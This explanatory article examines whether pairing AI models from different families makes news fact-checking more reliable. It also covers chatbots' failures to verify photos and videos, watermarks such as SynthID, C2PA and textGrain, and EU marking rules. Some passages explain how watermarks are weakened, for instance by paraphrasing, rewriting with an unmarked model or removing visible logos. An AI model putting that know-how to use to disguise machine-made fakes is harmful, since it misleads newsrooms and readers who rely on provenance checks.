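Agreement between two checkers is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini both wrongly confirm that the chancellor resigned on Monday. The editor now trusts a false story more than after a single check. Some developers mix models to avoid shared mistakes. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), for example, describes a checker for news summaries that uses models from different families, because two models from one family may accept the same unsupported claims.

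Two models from different companies can still fail for the same reason. Both may have learned a popular misconception, lack information about a recent event, or find the same forged article in a web search.

### How often two checkers fail together

A shared error is a false claim that both checkers accept. The first checker accepts a share p₁ of false claims, and the second accepts a share p₂. Each checker scores 1 for every false claim it accepts and 0 for every one it rejects. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the two checkers' scores. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, and positive if one checker is more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong.

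With unrelated mistakes, both checkers would accept a share p₁p₂ of the false claims. The covariance of the two columns is the difference between the actual share and p₁p₂. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the columns' standard deviations, and a column of ones and zeros has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

shared-error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

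If the checkers accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the first term is 0.005. The square roots are 0.3 and about 0.218, so the second term is about 0.065 × ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | False claims that both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated mistakes) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

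The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from a study of models whose error rates differ from those used here, so they serve only as an illustration. In this example, even a modest correlation makes shared errors several times more common than they would be if the models erred independently. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes less than a quarter of the shared errors.

### What a change of family gained

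The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 models with public parameters from five families. The models judged claims from five datasets, including simple factual statements, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and statements about the content of a passage.

The researchers compared families using probes rather than the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier that labels a claim true or false based on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the claim. They trained two kinds of probe on labelled claims. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

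| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Shared errors, same family | Shared errors, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, but shared errors fell by only about one percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Shared errors changed little because switching families mainly affects the correlation term in the formula, and about half of the shared errors came from p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy.

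Two of the five families complicate the comparison because they contained only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, shared errors with the logistic probe were 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. The one-point gain with the mass-mean probe remained, but it was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

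The rate of shared errors varied far more between individual pairs than between family averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. The pair with the least correlated errors did not always share the fewest errors. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, that pair shared errors on 12.8% of false claims, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

All the models judged fixed claims from existing datasets, not each other's fabrications. The results therefore don't measure a model's tendency to accept its own errors. That tendency is another reason for a newsroom not to check a story with the model that wrote it. The results are more relevant to a hoax supplied by a user, which neither model invented, than to an error that one of the models made itself.

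### Testing checkers with opposite claims

Measuring shared errors normally requires someone to establish which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues count some of these errors without doing that. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two must be true, and ask every checker about each statement separately.

For example, a tester could ask about "Merz was chancellor on 11 August 2026" and "Merz was not chancellor on 11 August 2026". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both statements, they share an error, and the tester can tell without knowing whether Merz was in office.

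Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs, and in 10 of them both accept the false statement. In six of those 10 pairs, both checkers also accept the true statement. The test then proves a shared-error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. The answers in a shared flip are consistent, so they look the same as two correct answers unless you know which statement is true.

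When the models answered in ordinary text, the test caught 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to answer yes to almost anything, which often makes them contradict themselves. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the test caught 30% to 78%. It may catch even fewer errors from a checker trained to be consistent, because such a checker can be wrong without contradicting itself.

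On three of the datasets, after the same correction, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' text answers both accepted were false. The test could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. A newsroom could use opposite claims to find out that a pair of checkers is unreliable, but a pair that passes the test could still accept the same false claims. The newsroom would also need opposites that can't both be false, which rules out pairs like "Merz resigned on Monday" and "Merz resigned on Tuesday."

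### Why accurate models choose the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group of models, using two public leaderboards based on multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

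When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller, after adjustment for accuracy and other recorded features. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

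These percentages can't replace ρ in the formula. A true-or-false check has only one wrong answer, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. The percentages also don't measure how often both models are wrong, which can fall as models improve. Two accurate models may therefore make very similar mistakes and still share fewer errors than two weak models whose mistakes differ more.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement indicates correctness on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, mostly by asking the same model the same question 50 times. Agreement among a model's answers only weakly predicted whether its most common answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

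GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three OpenAI models tested. On 77% of the science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the science questions, so high agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected from each model's general preference for certain options. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could have been chance. These samples are very small, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make two correct models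 look as though they shared an error.

### Nine judges worth about two

A newsroom might also ask more than two models and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A fact-checking system does much the same when it compares a claim with a retrieved passage.

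Kohli calculated how many unrelated votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average ρ)

Here k is the number of judges, and ρ covers all of a judge's errors, including rejecting true statements. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

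The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Judges with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% versus 77.7% and 91.2% versus 88.7%.

Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement was still some evidence that a verdict was correct. But nine judges whose errors were unrelated would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The sentence pairs were unusually hard, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

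The same problem appeared on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting offered no way to tell which model to believe. A newsroom may not know in advance which model is best either, but a panel can still protect it from choosing a poor one.

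Agreement between checkers may mean more when they work differently. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired each of three LLMs with a model designed to judge whether a passage supports a claim. When the two agreed on a scientific claim, they were right 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the LLM, which was more often than either model was right across all claims. But the researchers counted every disagreement as "not enough evidence", so the system gave that answer for 64% to 72% of claims, although it was correct for only about half.

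### The case for a mixed pair

The strongest evidence for using another family comes from tests in which models check each other's answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured how much a checker improves the answers that get through:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

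If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of those the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the tasks tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from other families. The more a model's answers resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

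This seems to conflict with the small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues found because the two studies set different tasks. Lu and colleagues had checkers judge answers from other models, so a checker from a different family could avoid some of the leniency that models show towards answers like their own. It has no such advantage when the claims are fixed. For news, Lu and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to unintended errors than to falsehoods that a user dictated.

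Two details weaken the case for fact-checking. Checking helped less on questions that depend on factual knowledge than on mathematics and logic, because a model needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. Lu and colleagues also counted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so some of their different-family checkers came from the same company as the model they checked.

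In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Together, one review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But in the 29 documents that GPT-5.4 also reviewed twice, the mixed pair found 57% of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude on its own work.

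Song also tried the method on 12 news articles. GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors in three reviews, and adding three reviews by Claude raised the total to 86.0%. This is encouraging, but the higher figure comes from six reviews instead of three.

A second checker can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. In the main experiment, such gaps accounted for about 9% of the false alarms from other companies' checkers, mostly cases where the checker labeled a real tool or feature as nonexistent. A news checker could similarly reject a true report about a minister who took office after the checker's training ended. If an editor publishes only what both checkers accept, adding the second can't let more false claims through, but it will probably block some true ones.

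### A different checker or a better one

The formula allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of improvement. Suppose a newsroom uses two checkers from the same family that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.36. It replaces the weaker one:

| Replacement | Its error rate | ρ | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Another family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
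| Same family, twice as accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Another family, twice as accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Another family, half as accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 3.3% |

In this invented example, halving the error rate helps slightly more than changing families, and doing both helps most. Switching to a checker from another family makes the results worse if that checker is inaccurate enough. The table holds ρ fixed as accuracy changes, which may overstate the benefit of accuracy if more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

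Gorbett and colleagues' measurements also suggest that improving accuracy helps more than mixing model families. When they replaced the models' text answers with the more accurate mass-mean probes, shared errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the correlation did not fall. Mixing families reduced shared errors by only one point.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that ability had a similar effect when models checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers, could not reliably find errors in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both models came from other companies. GPT-5 had more trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own.

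A model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy as a checker. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same evidence for 300 real claims. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a version three times as large judged only 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often, although when it did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one.

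Pavlíček and colleagues also directly tested using a checker from another model family. In one procedure, Qwen proposed quotations for and against a claim, and a second model audited them before the system reached a verdict. With the large Qwen model as auditor, 79% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 77% for a Google model of similar size. The Google auditor allowed more verdicts, which raised the number of correct results from 156 to 164, but a difference that small could be chance. They also found no sign that switching auditors made the system's errors more independent of those Qwen made when judging alone.

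In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google judge factual claims from memory, some with a number or name changed to make them false. The models' errors were not independent even though the models came from different companies. The error correlation was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. At least two of the three models accepted 42.7% of the claims with a false number and 11.9% of those with a false name.

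When the same three models received a trustworthy reference for every claim, the majority rejected all the false claims and accepted all the true ones. This was an easy test, because the references directly contradicted the false claims. Zhou and Lin therefore also tried scientific claims with passages from a simple keyword search, which often missed the relevant evidence. The models first checked each claim from memory, and the system looked for evidence only if the majority accepted it. The share of false claims accepted fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. The search covered genuine scientific abstracts, so the test doesn't show what would happen if all three models received the same forged document.

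## Images, video and the marks a generator leaves

Much fake news consists of a picture or a clip with very little text, like the invented Tagesschau graphics that ChatGPT made for CORRECTIV. A chatbot can often describe such a picture in detail, but finding out where it came from usually takes information that isn't visible in it.

### Describing a picture and tracing it

A reverse image search, such as Google's or TinEye's, turns a photo's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for a match in a database. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains that most chatbots instead describe the photo in words and search the web for those words, but many photos fit the same description. One OpenAI model mistook a photo from the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one from the war in Ukraine, because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

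A description of a picture helps even less in deciding whether it is real. "People wading through a flooded street" fits a photograph and a good fake equally well.

Coming from the same company as an image generator doesn't help a chatbot much in recognising the generator's images, because the two are often different models. ChatGPT answers questions in text, while OpenAI's Sora turned written descriptions into video. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro runs on a model called Gemini 3 Pro Image, but the Gemini chatbot can run on other models. Training one model to produce realistic pictures doesn't give another model a record of them. Even a single model that did both jobs might fail to recognise its own pictures, as language models often fail to recognise their own writing.

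In August 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten genuine news photographs. The testers asked whether each photo was real, who took it, where and when. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. Every chatbot labeled at least one of the real photos AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did this with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy at any news agency. Sometimes a model labeled a downloaded photo AI-generated but accepted a screenshot of it.

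All the models in that test are now more than a year old, and ten photos are too few to estimate a false positive rate. The test still shows that a chatbot may persuade people to dismiss a real photograph, a risk that testing only on fakes can't reveal.

### Fakes from the chatbot's own company

In *AI Fools Itself*, written for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested the opposite error. They used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims, then used a free online tool to remove the moving logo Sora had put on each one. They showed three chatbots the videos with and without the logo and asked about each version, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". They counted refusals to answer as failures.

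| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

ChatGPT did about as badly as Grok on videos from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, so the test gives no sign that chatbots are especially bad at detecting fakes from their own company. Gemini's lead on the videos without a logo could be chance, since there were only 20 videos. The chatbots did much better when the logo was present because they could read it, though Grok once mistook it for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

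An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether AI produced a piece of content. ChatGPT's answers included this caveat in only 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests, and were more often confident and wrong. Both ChatGPT and Gemini responded that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

The news agency AFP had found similar failures in November 2025. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a picture that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People looking for him asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, and it answered that the picture was authentic. AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it with Google's image generator, Nano Banana. In another case, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both accepted a Gemini-made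 picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as real. AFP reported these cases because the tools failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often the tools fail.

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 2026 as the closing date for the Sora app and September 2026 for its developer service, although old Sora videos can still circulate. OpenAI has also opened a public web page for checking whether images, audio files and PDFs came from its tools. The page doesn't accept video, so it can't check the clips in NewsGuard's test.

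### Hidden watermarks and signed metadata

NewsGuard also showed Gemini five images made with Nano Banana Pro, after removing their visible marks. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. Five tests are too few to establish a rate, because a detector that caught only half of such images would get all five right about one time in 32. Gemini could also read a hidden watermark that Google's generator had put in the images, an advantage it lacked with Sora.

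That watermark, SynthID, comes from Google DeepMind. The generator changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. When a user uploads a file and asks whether it is AI-generated, Gemini can check for the watermark instead of relying only on how the picture looks. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* introduced this check for images in November 2025, the month of AFP's report, and Google extended it to video and sound in December.

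Signed metadata works differently. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for records called Content Credentials, which travel inside a file:

1. The software that makes or edits the file writes down which tool it used and when.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the file and signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has altered the picture or the record without signing again, the check fails.

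Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard, so Content Credentials can also support the claim that a photo is real.

Content Credentials hold more information than SynthID, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora's download button kept the credentials and the browser's "Save as" command lost them. ChatGPT wrongly answered that a video which still had its credentials had none. SynthID is part of the picture itself. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, it usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, though many alterations together may destroy it. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, warns that internet users have built tools that they claim can remove it.

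In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT images would carry SynthID as well as Content Credentials. The fake Tagesschau graphics that ChatGPT made for CORRECTIV's August test should therefore have had both marks. Someone who saw such a graphic on TikTok might still find the SynthID mark with OpenAI's checking page, but not with Gemini, which recognises SynthID only in content from Google's own tools. The right checker for a hidden mark is usually the one from the company whose tool made the fake.

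But a mark doesn't show that the content is false. Google's detector responds if Google's models created or edited any part of a picture. If someone used Gemini to brighten a genuine photo of a protest, the result could carry the mark, and an opponent could present the mark as proof that the protest never happened.

### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to lie in the choice of words. Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* describes one of the founding methods, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the software does the following:

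1. It feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the output to sort all possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens somewhat, and the model then draws a token as usual.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each. Only "overcast" is on the green list. If the software triples the weight of green tokens, the chance of "overcast" rises to 75%.

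The method has much less effect where only one word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", a model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99%. Even if that word is on the red list and all the alternatives are green, tripling the alternatives' weight only raises their combined probability from 1% to about 3%. A factual passage therefore carries a weaker mark than a chatty one.

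The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the two lists at every position and counts how many of the text's tokens are green. In unmarked text, about half should be, so the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 green tokens, z is 4.2, a result that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would produce. A threshold of 117 green tokens gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

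This method makes the model use green words more often. Newer methods avoid that bias on average. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the random numbers used to pick each word. Those numbers come from the key and the last few words. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who has the list of moves can work out where they came from.

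OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities at each step. Together they average out to the model's own probabilities. The key selects one set, and the model makes a fresh random draw from it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the score that the detector uses. For each token, it computes a number Y between 0 and 1, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range if the text has no watermark and tends to be higher if it has one. The detector adds these up:

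score = −[ln(1 − Y₁) + ln(1 − Y₂) + … + ln(1 − Yₙ)]

Each token in unmarked text adds 1 to the score on average. Three tokens with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 6.9, well above the 3 expected for unmarked text. The score for 200 unmarked tokens averages 200 and exceeds about 234 only one time in a hundred.

### What editing does to a text watermark

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test results for textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate was only 17%.

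The watermark's detection rate also varies by language. OpenAI tested all 24 official EU languages and measured rates from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. It can strengthen the watermark in languages where detection is weak.

The green-list example helps explain the steep drop after editing. A position keeps its signal only if both the token and the context that determined its list are unchanged. If the list depends on one preceding token and someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, 56% of positions keep their signal. The expected number of green tokens then falls from 130 to 117, right at the threshold. If the list depends on four preceding tokens, only 24% of positions keep their signal, the expected number falls to 107, and the detector would catch about one text in ten.

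Longer texts can make up for some of this damage. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that people who thoroughly paraphrase a text still tend to leave fragments of the original. After such a rewrite, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. That is about 600 words, the length of a news article and much longer than most social media posts. The paper tested an older, different watermark, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures.

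Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect after heavy editing than a method Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) of the positions keep the watermark, and in which the model gave a probability of n^(−q) to everything other than the likeliest token. For very long texts, detection is possible under these conditions:

- **textGrain:** p + q < 1/2
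- **Aaronson's method:** 2p + q < 1

With p at 0.2 and q at 0.4, the first sum is 0.6, so no detector can find textGrain's mark. The second sum is 0.8, so Aaronson's mark can still be found. The result for textGrain assumes that the number of adjusted probability sets stays fixed as texts get longer. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat SynthID for text in OpenAI's own tests. That doesn't contradict this result, because those tests compared textGrain with SynthID rather than Aaronson's mark and used texts of ordinary length.

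A forger can have a model without a watermark rewrite the whole story, which is easier than changing words by hand. That model chooses nearly every word anew, so little of the first model's pattern is left. If Claude does the rewriting, the story acquires Claude's watermark, even if ChatGPT or a person wrote it first. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, so the detector would flag an accurate Polish newspaper report that Claude had translated into English.

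### When a detector finds nothing

Many machine-made items never had a mark that a detector could find. Outside the EU, ChatGPT doesn't watermark its text by default, and companies that build on OpenAI's models have to switch the watermark on. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer controls how it selects words, so they can leave the watermark out. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for all current Claude models, but warns that six older ones may not carry them reliably when a customer changes the randomness settings. Short answers and computer code often leave a model too little choice of words to create a detectable pattern.

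A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the passage. Suppose half the passages an editor receives came from ChatGPT with a watermark, and people wrote the rest. Using OpenAI's figures for 200 tokens, a passage in which the detector finds no watermark still has a 17% chance of coming from ChatGPT. If someone has changed a quarter of the words in every ChatGPT passage, the chance is 46%, barely below the initial 50%. Both figures would be higher if some of the passages came from models that leave no mark.

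Some companies explain what a missing mark means better than others. OpenAI draws no conclusion when its image-checking page finds no mark. Google tells users on its help page that an image without a SynthID mark "wasn’t created or edited by Google AI", although it acknowledges on the same page that alterations can make the mark undetectable.

### The EU's marking duties in December 2026

Most of these text watermarks exist because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. OpenAI dropped an earlier plan for a text watermark in 2024, after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one, according to Search Engine Journal.

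Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes how the duty came into force in two steps. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older systems had a grace period until 2 December, which has now ended. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August.

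Enforcement is at an early stage. Poland was the first EU country to set up an enforcement office, which opened on 28 October, and the EU is still drafting common technical standards, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed its section for providers. The code doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens, which includes many false posts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers.

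The EU AI Act separates the duty to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it from the duty to tell readers where it came from. People and organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a publisher can therefore print a fully AI-written article without a label, while Claude's watermark can flag an email that the model only proofread. Anthropic answers that light proofreading usually changes too few words for a detector to find the watermark.

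Readers can't yet check text for themselves. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations, including media and fact-checkers. OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions, which seems to leave out most newsrooms. It says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI, as "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.
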